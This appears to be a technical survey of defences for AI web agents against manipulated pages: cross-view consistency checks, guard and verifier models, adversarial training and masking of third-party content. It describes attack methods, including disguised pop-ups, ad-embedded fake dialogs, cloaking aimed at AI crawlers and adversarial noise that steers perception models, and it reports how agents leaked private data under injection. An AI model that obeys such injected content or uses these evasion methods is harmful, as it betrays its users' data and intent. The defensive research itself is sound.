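Some text exists only to give screen-reader users context that sighted people get from the layout. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), a chapter of a yearly report based on a crawl of millions of websites, explains that developers usually place such text off screen, clip it or give it a box of zero size. About 16% of desktop websites have one of the common style classes for this purpose.

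WordPress' *The CSS class screen-reader-text* gives one standard way to visually hide text meant for screen readers. It shrinks the text's box to 1 pixel by 1 pixel and clips it. This would match the style rules for tiny boxes and for clipping in the live-web study of injections. PhantomLint's OCR test would probably report every word as hidden. The Sentinel's style tests would not flag the text because its opacity and font size stay normal.

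A filter could exempt text with a well-known class name, but an attacker could then use that name to evade it. Removing the text without raising an alarm would be safer, although the agent would lose any context it provided.

Closed menus are also common. HTTP Archive found the `aria-expanded` attribute, which indicates whether a section is open or closed, on 40% of desktop pages. A check could use this attribute to predict which content should be missing from the screen. The check could also open the menu and look again, but neither test shows that the content is honest.

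The opposite mismatch, an element on the screen but not in the accessibility tree, may be even more common. About 66% of pages use `aria-hidden`. Many of the elements it hides are probably decorative icons with no text to compare, so 66% is an upper limit on the share of pages where the attribute causes a text mismatch.

### Missing elements on phone screens

The best counts of missing elements come from Android apps. *Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale* (Li, 2022) presents CLAY, a set of 59,555 screens for which people compared the layout with a screenshot. Zhang and colleagues report that 10.6% of the layout entries in CLAY have no valid visual counterpart, and that 37.4% of the screens have at least one such entry.

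These figures may be too high. When two people examined 250 entries that CLAY's annotators had marked as invalid or as background, they agreed that 114 (46%) were absent from the screen. If the same share applied to all the invalid entries, the 10.6% would fall to about 5%. This correction is rough because the sample also included background entries and had at most three entries per screen. The figures also describe phone apps, and web pages may differ.

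The same judgement is also hard for software. Li trained a model to find the invalid entries from the screenshot and the layout together, and it reached an F1 score of 82.7%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged entries that are invalid, with recall, the share of invalid entries the model finds. If precision and recall were equal, about one in six flagged entries would be valid.

A rule that flagged any missing element would therefore stop an agent on many ordinary screens. The pixel rule causes far fewer interruptions because it tests only the element the agent has chosen.

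### Labels that describe instead of repeat

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) limit how far a control's accessible name may differ from its visible text. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.3 Label in Name (Level A)* explains that the name must contain that text. The rule mainly helps people who control a computer by voice, since they say the words they see. If the name doesn't contain those words, their command fails, or they may trigger the control by accident when they say its hidden name.

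Mismatches can arise without bad intent. A written label overrides the visible text, so a developer who updates the text on a button but forgets the label creates a mismatch.

The crawler that Zhang and colleagues ran on live websites used the label rule's looser test, which flags a pair of texts only if neither contains the other.

This "no containment" rule avoids flagging many harmless labels, because developers often make a label descriptive by adding words to the visible text. It also allows labels that are shorter than the visible text. The next table applies both rules to several examples, most of them from W3C.

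| Visible text | Accessible name | Label in Name | No-containment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Search for a value | passes | passes |
| First Name: | first name | passes | passes |
| Name (required) | Name | passes | passes |
| ABC, on a spelling button | Spell check | does not apply | flags |
| Cancel | Confirm booking | fails | flags |

W3C exempts the spelling button because its letters act as a symbol. A simple text comparison can't distinguish a symbol from a word, so it would flag this button along with the misleading "Cancel" button.

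It is unclear how many pages break the Label in Name rule. HTTP Archive reports that violations are the fourth most common accessibility error on Squarespace sites and among the five most common on Adobe Experience Manager sites, but these rankings don't show what share of pages have the error. Mismatches could occur on many pages, since 70% of desktop pages use written labels. About 28% of desktop buttons get their name from one, though many of these buttons have only an icon, with no visible text to contradict.

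### The 225 natural mismatches

The crawler visited 38 live websites and collected 225 mismatches that nobody had planted. Of these, 105 were between visible text and a tooltip, 55 were between visible text and a written label, and 65 were outdated values. Such mismatches are therefore easy to find, but the total does not show what share of pages or elements have one.

A check can avoid most of the tooltip mismatches by comparing the visible text with the accessible name instead of with every attribute. The tooltip is the last source in the name computation, so it rarely supplies the name of a button or link that has its own text. The label rule would then apply mainly to the 55 written labels.

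A threshold for how much two texts may differ would not separate honest mismatches from attacks. Zhang and colleagues compared the 225 natural pairs with the 120 web pairs they had edited for their experiments. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the median edit distance was 0.80 for the natural pairs and 0.89 for the edited ones. In both groups, the median pair had no words in common. On each of five measures, 93% to 100% of the edited pairs fell within the range that covers the middle 90% of natural pairs.

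Some honest mismatches are also hard to confirm from the pixels. Two model annotators read the screenshots without seeing the DOM, and the researchers kept only the 182 mismatches where both read the expected text. This excluded 23 of the 65 outdated values, which tended to be in very small type. An OCR-based check would probably struggle with the same text.

### Late content and live values

The crawler found outdated values by saving the DOM, waiting for a fixed time and then taking the screenshot, so the number it found depends on the length of the wait as well as on the websites. Agent software that captures both views almost at once should have fewer such mismatches, but it can't avoid them entirely.

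Many pages are built to change after they load. HTTP Archive found that 33% of desktop pages use `aria-live`, an attribute that makes screen readers announce updates. The attribute is used for form messages as well as live feeds, so not all of these pages change constantly, and other pages change without using it.

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how web agents cope with irregular pages, describes delayed responses, failed updates, shifting layouts and unexpected pop-ups as ordinary features of real websites. A pop-up may trip the top-element rule even though nobody is attacking. The alarm is still useful, because the agent's click would land on the pop-up instead of the button.

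Timing errors are easier to rule out than most other honest mismatches. The software can save the DOM before and after the screenshot. If the value differs between the two copies, the comparison is unreliable and the software should repeat it. A mismatch that persists over several captures is more likely to come from a deliberate label, a coding error or an attack. This method may never give a stable result for a ticker that changes several times a second, but an agent seldom needs to click on one.

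### Fonts and decoys

Some websites use custom fonts to protect their data from scrapers. The DOM contains rarely used characters, and only the site's own font draws them as digits. A person sees a normal number, while a program that reads the DOM gets meaningless symbols. The rendering rule flags these pages because the text in the pixels doesn't match the text in the DOM.

*WebFovea* describes how one agent handles such numbers. The agent works mainly from screenshots, but it has a tool called `read_text` for checking a value it has already read. The tool returns up to 600 characters of DOM text near a given label. It replaces every disguised character with a question mark and reports how many it replaced. If the screen showed 1,249, for example, the tool might return `?,???`, so the agent would know it could not confirm the number from the DOM.

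Discarding every passage with disguised characters instead could remove information the agent needs. On one website, the disguised characters made up only 3.5% of a line, but they were the number the agent needed. If a check allowed for OCR errors by accepting any line in which at least 95% of the characters matched, it would accept this line without verifying the number. It would also accept a line in which an attacker had changed only the price.

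With the question marks, a view can count as providing no evidence, rather than as agreeing or conflicting, which avoids a false alarm on an honest site. But a malicious site could disguise its own digits to prevent the comparison, so an agent should not treat missing evidence as agreement when it is about to spend money. The tool's benefit is also unproven. The agent used it in five of the six tasks chosen to test it, and it corrected none of them, partly because the agent searched for short, ambiguous labels, one of which matched 124 elements.

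Other anti-scraping measures add decoy elements, split text into pieces or encode it. Bai and colleagues added moderate amounts of such noise to ten simulated websites and tested eight models that received both screenshots and HTML. The share of task milestones the models reached fell by 2 to 6 percentage points compared with the clean sites. Agents can often work despite this noise, so a check that stopped at every decoy could reduce task completion more than the decoys do.

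### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if manipulated pages are rare. Let m be the share of pages that are manipulated, d the share of those that the check detects, and f its false alarm rate on honest pages. The probability that an alarm is real is

P(manipulated | alarm) = dm / (dm + f(1 − m)).

If one page in 10,000 is manipulated, a million pages include 100 manipulated ones. A check that detects 90% of manipulated pages and flags 5% of honest ones would catch 90 of them. It would also flag 49,995 of the 999,900 honest pages, so only about one flagged page in 556 would be manipulated.

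None of these three numbers was measured. The live-web study confirmed injections on about one page in 100,000, but it missed many kinds of manipulation. At that rate, only about one alarm in 5,600 would be real. The 5% false alarm rate may be too low for simple rules, because many sites use screen-reader-only text.

False alarms also add up over a task. If an agent visits 20 honest pages and the alarms are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

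1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

False alarms are unlikely to be independent because pages on one site share menus, labels and fonts. Suppose that 5% of sites set off the check on every page and the others never do. If each task stays on one site, an agent would meet false alarms in only 5% of its tasks, but on every page in those tasks. Averaged over all pages, the false alarm rate is still 5%, the same as if each page had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, so developers also need to know how the alarms are distributed.

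### Checking only consequential actions

One way to reduce interruptions is to check only actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo, such as submitting a payment. The table assumes one such action in a 20-page task and keeps the other assumptions, including that one check in 10,000 involves a manipulation.

| What the software checks | False alarms per check | Tasks with a false alarm | Alarms that are real |
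|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 pages | 5% | 64% | 1 in 556 |
| One consequential action | 5% | 5% | 1 in 556 |
| One consequential action | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 in 57 |

Checking fewer actions greatly reduces interruptions, but it doesn't make each alarm more likely to be real. Making alarms more reliable requires a lower false alarm rate or a higher share of manipulated pages among those checked. If attackers concentrated on payment pages, so that one in 1,000 was manipulated, about one alarm in seven would be real under the assumptions in the last row.

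A check on a single element should have a lower false alarm rate than a check on the whole page, but it may not get as low as 0.5%. The certificate check's error rate on simple web tasks was 6% to 10% even when the views agreed. Later sections cover the false alarms of model-based verifiers and guard models.

Narrow checks also miss harm that begins before the step they cover. If a false price on the seventh page leads the agent to choose the wrong hotel, the final booking button may not have been manipulated at all. The software would have to check the information behind the decision as well as the button, and each additional check adds false alarms.

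Whether an interruption is worthwhile depends on the possible loss. Suppose that each alarm costs the user one unit of inconvenience and that a detected manipulation would otherwise have caused a loss of H units. With a 5% false alarm rate, the check pays for itself only if

0.00009H > 0.050085,

or H is greater than about 556. Opening the wrong menu is nowhere near 556 times as bad as answering a question. An unwanted hotel booking could be, particularly if it is non-refundable and the question takes only a few seconds. This assumes that the user reads each warning carefully, which may be optimistic after hundreds of false ones.

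## When does agreement between views prove nothing?

The check can find no conflict on a manipulated page, in which case the agent goes ahead. This error is more dangerous than a false alarm, which interrupts the user needlessly. A dishonest hotel can cause it by giving its booking button the same false label on the screen and in the accessibility tree.

How far to trust a page that passes depends on how many manipulated pages would pass too. With m, d and f again standing for the share of manipulated pages, the detection rate and the false alarm rate,

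P(manipulated | no alarm) = (1 − d)m / ((1 − d)m + (1 − f)(1 − m)).

Suppose that one page in 10,000 is manipulated and that the check flags 5% of honest pages. If it detects 90% of manipulated pages, only about one in 95,000 of the pages that pass is manipulated. If every attacker makes the views match, the check detects no manipulated pages and the figure is about one in 9,500, slightly worse than the one in 10,000 with no check. Agreement then slightly raises the probability that a page is manipulated, because the check flags only honest pages, whose views sometimes disagree.

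Agreement between views is evidence that the observations have not been manipulated only to the extent that some of the views are outside the attacker's control. The detection rate depends on the attackers as well as on the check, so a rate measured on attacks that change only one view will fall as attackers learn to change every view.

### The same idea in rootkit detection

Researchers tried this kind of comparison on a different problem two decades ago. A rootkit is malicious software that conceals itself, often by altering the operating system's answer when a program asks for a list of files. Wang, Beck and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster*, call their method a cross-view diff. To find hidden files, the tool works as follows:

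1. It asks the operating system for a list of files in the ordinary way.
2. It makes a second list by reading the disk's master file table directly.
3. It reports any file that is only in the second list.

A rootkit that filters the operating system's results leaves the table intact, so the comparison exposes the files it hides. The tool exposed all ten programs the researchers tried, which hid files by six different techniques. The scan caused no false alarms on eight computers, and Wang and colleagues think this is because legitimate programs rarely hide anything. Legitimate web pages, however, often hide content.

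Even the low-level list only approximates the truth. A rootkit called FU removed its processes from the kernel's own list, so a scan of that list missed them too. The tool could find them only by reading another structure that the kernel keeps for other purposes. For more certainty, a user could restart the computer from a clean CD and scan the disk while the rootkit wasn't running.

Rutkowska (2005), in *Thoughts about Cross-View based Rootkit Detection*, replied that an intruder can falsify low-level views too, and that each deeper scan prompts intruders to interfere at a deeper level. Even more simply, a rootkit can detect the scanner and stop hiding files from it. The two lists then match, even when the clean CD is used. According to Rutkowska, many rootkits already did this.

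Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by running the scan from inside every program on the computer, so that a rootkit can't hide from ordinary programs without also hiding from the detector. When the scan runs inside an antivirus scanner, the comparison exposes hidden files and the scanner recognises visible ones. In one test, a scanner that already had the right signatures missed a common rootkit until the researchers added the comparison.

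*Strider GhostBuster* (2004), the team's first report on the tool, states the lesson for attackers: "The best way to hide is not trying to hide." A false statement shown openly on a web page, such as one about a hotel's cancellation policy, is not trying to hide, and no antivirus signature exists for it.

### Who supplies the views of a page?

The DOM can't serve the same role as the disk, even though the browser derives the screenshot and the accessibility tree from it, because the site supplies the DOM. A check that compares a dishonest site's DOM with its screenshot is comparing two views that both come from the site. The same problem arises with an advertiser who controls every view of one rectangle on the page.

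Comparing views still catches accidental errors and attackers who can't or don't change every view. But it failed completely when attacks on the evidence-carrying agent targeted two unhardened views together.

A few facts about a page come from the browser rather than the page itself: which domain the browser is connected to, which frame contains an element, and which element would receive a click. A site can choose its domain name and arrange its elements, but it can't make an uncompromised browser misreport them. These facts are a web agent's closest equivalent to the master file table. The agent can use them to establish that a button belongs to an advertisement, but not that the button's text is true.

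### A false message in every view

An attacker who adds a visible message to a page normally changes both the screenshot and the accessibility tree with no extra effort. In *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how each view contributes to the harm. One copy of Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, acted as the attacker and wrote HTML, which software inserted into the live page. A second copy, acting as the agent, worked on MiniWoB++ tasks with invented private data, such as passwords, in its prompt. The attack succeeded if those data appeared in one of the agent's actions.

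The researchers kept the attacker's actions the same and varied only which views reached the agent in altered form. They ran 1,000 episodes for each condition.

| Altered views | Agent completed the task safely | Agent leaked private data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | not applicable |
| Accessibility tree only | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| Screenshot only | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Both | 15.8% | 35.7% |

A truthful screenshot reduced leaks by about 12 percentage points compared with the last row. A truthful accessibility tree reduced them by 1.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training concentrates on text and leaves models more vulnerable to fake dialogs and forms in images. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and it used only one model.

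The result doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that models often trust the text over the pixels. They asked models what a control displayed, whereas in these attacks the agent was asked to do something. A model could easily rely on the text when reporting what a control displays and on the image when deciding whether to follow a request.

A consistency check could detect a mismatch only in the two middle rows. An attacker who inserts HTML into a real page produces the condition in the last row, so the check would have no mismatch to detect.

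### Training the agent instead

Liu and colleagues' own defence doesn't depend on a contradiction. They trained a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, to stay on its task despite false content, with the 27B model as its teacher. The training has three stages:

1. Imitation. The student learns from the teacher's successful episodes as an agent, with and without attacks, and from its successful episodes as an attacker.
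2. Oracle-guided training. A model that can see both the clean page and the attacked page writes out reasoning that leads to the correct action and never mentions the attack. The student learns to produce this reasoning and action from the attacked page alone.
3. Self-play. The student plays both agent and attacker, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles.

In the last stage, the agent gains 1 point if it completes the task without a leak and loses 1 point otherwise, so refusing to act doesn't pay. The attacker gains 1 point for a leak and loses 1 point otherwise. The software runs a group of episodes on each task and scores each episode against the others:

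A(n) = (r(n) − r̄) / (σ + ε).

Here r(n) is the reward in episode n, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the choices in episodes with a positive A(n) more likely.

The researchers tested the result on 28 MiniWoB++ tasks kept out of training and on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark with more realistic websites. The 27B model was the attacker in every test.

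| | MiniWoB++: leaks | MiniWoB++: tasks completed | VisualWebArena: leaks | VisualWebArena: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| After imitation | 16.8% | 19.5% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| After oracle-guided training | 15.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 8.2% |
| After self-play | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| Security prompt, no training | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
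| Full training and security prompt | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

The full training roughly halved leaks on both benchmarks, and self-play accounted for most of the reduction. It also clearly raised the number of completed tasks on MiniWoB++. On VisualWebArena, the completion rate rose from 6.2% to 10.2%, about four more tasks in 100, which could be chance.

A security prompt alone prevented more leaks than all of the training. With the prompt, the untrained model completed only about three fewer tasks on VisualWebArena than without it, and no fewer on MiniWoB++. Liu and colleagues argue that the prompt makes the agent too cautious to be useful, citing its 3.1% success rate on VisualWebArena. The stronger argument for training is that the trained model with the prompt completed 25.0% of the MiniWoB++ tasks, compared with 15.3% for the prompt alone.

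The training also targets a single harm, the leaking of private data. An agent that has learned to ignore fake login forms may still believe a false price, because it can act on the price without doing anything unusual. Liu and colleagues say they could extend the method to other harms by changing the rewards, but someone would have to define each harm in advance.

### Words that exist only as pixels

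Some content appears in only one view, so a check has nothing to compare it with. The words in a photograph of a price list, for example, may have no counterpart in the DOM. A canvas, a rectangle in which a page's scripts draw directly, can display an entire form that the DOM represents as a single element.

The rules for single elements are little help either. All the buttons drawn on a canvas belong to the same element, so the top-element rule can't distinguish them. They also have no accessible names or link addresses of their own unless the developer has added those separately.

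A stricter check could flag any words in the pixels that are missing from the DOM, but it would also flag logos, charts and photographs of shop fronts on legitimate sites. An attacker could easily pass the check by putting the words in the picture's description, since whoever supplies a picture usually supplies its description.

It is safer to treat such words as text that the agent can't confirm from the DOM, like the disguised digits in the last section. The agent could still look at photographs of the hotel room, but it would ask the user before relying on a price that appears only in a picture.

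### A different page for agents

The views can also agree because a site sends agents a false page that people never receive. Search engines have long faced a similar trick, called cloaking, in which a site shows their crawlers one page and visitors another to improve its ranking. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company SPLX had demonstrated a version aimed at AI tools. SPLX built a website for an invented product designer. According to CyberScoop, people saw an ordinary professional biography, while crawlers like those used by ChatGPT, Perplexity and OpenAI's Atlas browser received a different version. The site told crawlers from people by the user-agent header, a line in each request that identifies the visiting software.

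An agent that runs in an ordinary browser may send that browser's usual header, so a site would have to recognise the agent by other signs. *A Whole New World* (2025), a paper on pages that only agents can see, lists traces of automation tools such as Playwright, artificial mouse movements and forms filled in instantly. Some developers also publish ways to recognise their agents.

The agent's software could respond by fetching the address again from another client and comparing the two pages. This is the closest web equivalent of the clean CD, because it adds a view that the attacker may not control. It should work against a site like SPLX's, which would return the page that people see if the request had a normal browser's header.

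Against a more careful site, the second client has to pass as a person. If it passes with probability s, the check can catch at most a fraction s of the false pages. An automated browser in a data centre might receive the same false page as the agent, and the match would then prove nothing. The user's everyday browser would be more likely to pass as a person, much as GhostBuster's scan was harder to evade when it ran inside ordinary programs.

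The evidence on how easily sites can recognise such a client is mixed. Kang and colleagues had to combine network and behavioural features for their perfect result, because no single feature was enough to identify an agent. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with people on a test site. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people, while browser characteristics were less useful when several agents shared them. Cloudflare's commercial bot detector caught only one of the seven.

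A second client that loads one page and leaves gives a site little behaviour to analyse, so the site is less likely to recognise it as automated. But a site could send every visitor the honest page first and replace it only once the visitor's behaviour looks automated. The second client would leave before receiving the replacement.

A second fetch would also cause false alarms, because a legitimate hotel site may show two visitors different prices, advertisements or languages. It is poorly suited to pages behind a login or halfway through a purchase, where repeating the request could change something. It is probably best used to confirm a few public facts, such as a listed price. No one appears to have published a test of a second fetch as a defence for web agents.

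### A second model as verifier

A developer can also use a model to compare the views. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests two such checks, added to an agent whose design already prevents injected instructions from creating new actions. In this agent, a planning model writes the whole plan in advance without access to the screen, including branches for expected situations. While the plan runs, a perception model answers questions about the page, such as where the button on a cookie notice is.

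Text on the page can't add steps to this plan. But if the page misleads the perception model, the agent may take the wrong branch or click in the wrong place. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and their two checks are meant to detect it:

- DOM Consistency gives a verifier model the DOM, the plan's instruction and the proposed click position. The verifier flags a click that doesn't fit the DOM, such as one on a transparent overlay or inside an advertisement.
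- Multi-Modal Consensus adds a second verifier, usually from a different developer. It receives the screenshot, the instruction and the perception model's answer, and looks for anything suspicious in the image or for an answer that doesn't match it.

If a verifier reports an attack, the agent stops and the user receives a record of what happened. In the tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 examined the DOM and GPT-5 examined the screenshot.

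The first attack placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Many sites show real cookie notices, so the agent normally plans to find and dismiss one.

DOM Consistency illustrates the shared-source argument, because the check worked only when the attacker couldn't write the relevant part of the DOM. In a static Google banner, the advertiser supplies only a picture and a link, and the standard code around them contains the word "Advertisement". The verifier saw this label and flagged the click. In an HTML5 banner, the advertiser also supplies markup. The DOM text that reached the verifier described a cookie notice instead of an advertisement, so the check failed.

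The static banner also failed to deceive the agent when the plan searched the DOM for a button element, because an advertiser who supplies a picture can draw a button but can't add one to the DOM.

The researchers measured how often the checks flagged attacks and how often they flagged harmless tasks.

| | DOM Consistency | Multi-Modal Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Attack used | static banner | HTML5 banner |
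| Attack runs flagged | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms, browser tasks | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| False alarms, other desktop tasks | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| False alarms, all tasks | 4 of 17 (24%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |

The detection rates can't be compared because the checks faced different attacks. The attack itself may also have failed in some of the unflagged runs. With so few runs, the 95% interval is 26% to 88% for 6 of 10 and 7% to 50% for 4 of 17.

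The false alarm figures are cumulative over five attempts at each task. On the first attempt, DOM Consistency flagged none of the eight browser tasks and Multi-Modal Consensus flagged two. All the false alarms on browser tasks occurred when a verifier mistook a real cookie notice for a fake. The researchers had instructed the verifiers to look only for attacks in advertising banners, and they expect broader instructions to cause more false alarms.

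If one task in 10,000 involved an attack, a check that caught 60% of attacks and flagged 24% of harmless tasks would raise about 3,900 false alarms for each attack it caught. The checks are also expensive. Running the 17 tasks up to five times cost $5.40 in model fees for the protected agent alone, $11.57 with DOM Consistency and $18.37 with Multi-Modal Consensus.

### An attack on the model instead of the page

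The case for a second model comes from fault-tolerant computing, where several independently written programs solve the same problem and disagreement between them signals a fault. Foerster and colleagues expected something similar with images, because an image designed to mislead one model often has no effect on another.

The researchers' second attack succeeded without having to mislead the verifier's vision. An advertisement contained what looked like random noise, tuned to the perception model. When the plan required the link to a database of natural products on a medicines website, the model returned the position of a link to one particular drug, with the explanation that the drug was classed as a natural product. The verifiers received a real link, an accurate DOM and a plausible reason, and they did not flag the click even when the researchers accepted a high false alarm rate.

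The page's views agreed in this case, and their text was true. The model misread them, so comparing the views could not have revealed the error. The verifiers in this study judged an answer that already came with a justification. A verifier that had to find the link without seeing the first model's answer might have chosen a different position.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on one page and one small open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, whose internal workings they could access. They report no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

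### Altered copies of one screenshot

Chandwaney and Mukherjee, in *Mitigating Visual Prompt Injection via Image Manipulation and Consensus Evaluation*, propose testing the model's reading of a screenshot directly. The software makes several altered copies, for example by reducing the number of colours or applying a brightness threshold. It gives the model the original and the copies separately, and if the answers differ, it raises a security flag or asks the user. In some copies, noise tuned to exact pixel values may lose its effect, and text too faint for a person to notice may disappear.

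Chandwaney and Mukherjee describe the design in their summary but report no test of it. Research on a related attack gives it some support. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (2024) found that small malicious patches in an image are very sensitive to random changes in the pixels. However, Foerster and colleagues had already tuned their advertisement to withstand slight random noise. An attacker who knew which alterations the software used could try to tune an attack to withstand those too. The next section covers a benchmark of attacks that adapt to defences.

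Making the copies can take little extra computation. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026), a study of misleading images, reports that two methods of regenerating an image added 2.3% and 21.8% to the computation. Asking the model about every copy would add far more. Small print on a page nobody has manipulated might also become unreadable in some copies and cause false alarms.

All the copies come from the same screenshot, so they share any false content in it. If the hotel's button displays "Cancel" but confirms the booking, the model will read "Cancel" in every copy that is still legible, and the answers will agree.

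## How do consistency checks compare and combine with other defences?

A consistency check works by detecting mismatches between views, so it cannot catch a false message that appears in all of them. Two other kinds of defence don't need a mismatch. A guard model checks for content that resembles an attack, and a masking system hides content written by people the user has no reason to trust.

The same content can pass one test and fail another. The booking page's mislabelled "Cancel" button has conflicting views, but neither label looks like an attack, and both come from the hotel. A visible guest review that tells agents to send the user's passwords to a stranger has views that agree, but it looks like an attack and comes from a third party. If a guest review falsely reports that the pool is closed, its views agree and it doesn't look like an attack, so the only warning sign is that a third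 party wrote it.

### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that decides whether the agent may proceed. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgentGuard*, trained one that runs alongside the agent:

1. At each step, the software sends the screenshot, the page's text and the user's request to the guard while the agent plans its action.
2. The guard writes out its reasoning, then a verdict on whether the page contains an injection.
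3. If the verdict is no, the software carries out the agent's action.
4. If the verdict is yes, the software asks the user, and ends the task if the user declines to continue.

The larger version of the guard takes 3.2 seconds per step. The agents in the study take 5.4 to 7.7 seconds, so the guard finishes first and adds no delay.

On 1,000 synthetic pages like those in its training data, the guard caught 98.4% of injections with no false alarms. On a set of pop-up attacks placed on popular websites, it caught 90%. It also flagged about 8% of the harmless pages in that set, judging by the accuracy, recall and precision that Chen and colleagues report.

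WebAgentGuard receives a screenshot and text from the page's HTML, but its design has no step that compares them. The software strips styles, scripts and attributes from the HTML before passing the displayed text to the guard. This removes most of what a consistency check needs, including written labels, link addresses and the styles that hide text. The injected instructions in the training pages appeared in both the screenshot and the text, so the guard could learn to give the right verdict without detecting a mismatch.

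SnapGuard, which Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe in *SnapGuard*, reads only the screenshot and uses no large model. Its first test measures how varied the image is. If g is the strength of the change in brightness at a pixel, the score is the variance of g over the whole image:

φ = mean(g²) − (mean(g))².

A busy web page has a high score φ, and a large plain dialog lowers it. SnapGuard treats an image as suspicious if φ is below 4,450, a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless images.

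SnapGuard's second test looks for phrases that prompt an action, such as requests for credentials. SnapGuard runs OCR on the screenshot and on a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which makes faint text easier to read, and then merges the two readings. Comparing them instead could expose hidden text, because a person probably can't see text that appears only in the second reading.

Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on data matched to WAInjectBench, a benchmark for injection detectors, with 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless images. SnapGuard caught an average of 66% of malicious images across eight kinds of attack, though the rate ranged from 13% to 82%. Its false alarm rate averaged 9% and was 14% on full screenshots. GPT-4o with a detection prompt caught 55% and raised no false alarms, but it took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 for SnapGuard.

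The same test included JailGuard, which compares a model's answers on altered copies of an image. JailGuard caught only 8% of the attacks and flagged 28% of the harmless images, which is discouraging for Chandwaney and Mukherjee's proposal to check screenshots in a similar way.

WebSentinel comes closer to cross-view checking. Du and colleagues say it tests whether a region of the page is consistent in meaning with the content around it. This could expose an instruction to an AI inside a hotel description, but it compares parts of a page with each other rather than different views of the same part. It also needs repeated model calls, which Chen and colleagues criticise as slow.

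*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourth guard, WARD, which uses the user's task, the screenshot and the HTML to classify a page as malicious or benign. Like WebAgentGuard, it gives a single verdict based on both views of the page. None of the four guards runs a cross-view consistency check. A guard that receives both views might notice a contradiction without such a check, but the agents in earlier tests often followed one view and gave no sign of noticing a conflict.

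### Pop-ups that look ordinary

Guards learn what attacks look like, so an attacker can respond by disguising the attack. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built pop-ups that resemble everyday notices, such as a request to sign in again. Nothing in the visible text is suspicious, but the button leads to a harmful destination, which is in the HTML but not in the screenshot.

The researchers tested two agents, both running on the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. One received only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's controls. A run counted as a compromise if the agent requested the attacker's file, typed into the attacker's sign-in form or granted a permission before the defence stepped in. Each agent went through 180 fixed pages three times. The researchers then let a model revise each page in response to the defence's feedback, with at most ten attempts, and also ran the revised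 pages three times.

| Defence | Screenshots only: fixed pages | Screenshots only: adapted pages | With list of controls: fixed pages | With list of controls: adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| WARD (2 billion parameters) | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

WARD made almost no difference, although it had prevented every compromise in a separate test using pop-ups with explicit malicious requests. Compromise rates with WARD on the adapted pages were higher than those with no defence on the fixed pages, presumably because the revisions also made the pop-ups more persuasive.

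Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from the variance test, and plain borders in the second agent's screenshots pushed most pages below the threshold, so SnapGuard's early success had little to do with recognising attacks. DeAction, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's task, performed best for the second agent, but it also raised an alarm in 43 of that agent's 60 runs on harmless pages.

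The researchers then retrained WARD on their attack pages. Compromises fell from 91.5% to 0% for the screenshot-only agent and from 87.0% to 0% for the other agent. But false alarms on harmless versions of the same pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% and 76.7%, respectively. At the higher rate, the guard is close to flagging every pop-up. On harmless pop-ups from another benchmark, false alarms rose from 0% to 45.6% and 42.1%.

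The 0% result also doesn't show that the retrained guard would withstand an attacker who revised the pop-ups again, because the starting rates of 91.5% and 87.0% are those for the fixed pages.

The destination rule for single elements might do better here because it checks the address, which a guard limited to the screenshot can't see. A "Sign in" button on a shop's page that leads to an unrelated domain would fail the rule whatever the pop-up's wording. However, many legitimate sites also send users to another company's domain to sign in. The benchmark did not include such a rule.

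The benchmark also could not fairly test a comparison of the text in the screenshot and the DOM. The second agent received the pop-up's words only through the screenshot, which is a mismatch. But every page's background was a picture of a real website, so most of the words on the harmless pages would have been missing from the DOM too.

### Hiding what third parties wrote

A masking system doesn't have to recognise an attack. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, assume that the site's owner is honest and marks every element whose content the owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and advertisements. The system then works as follows:

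1. Before the agent sees the page, a script hides each marked element and puts a numbered placeholder in its place.
2. If the agent needs something from a hidden element, it sends a question to a second, quarantined model and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list.
3. The quarantined model reads the element and answers. The software passes the answer on only if it has the right type.

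This channel can't carry an injected instruction, because a choice from at most ten options conveys no more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. The defence works equally well whether the attacker changed one view or all of them, because the agent sees none of the content.

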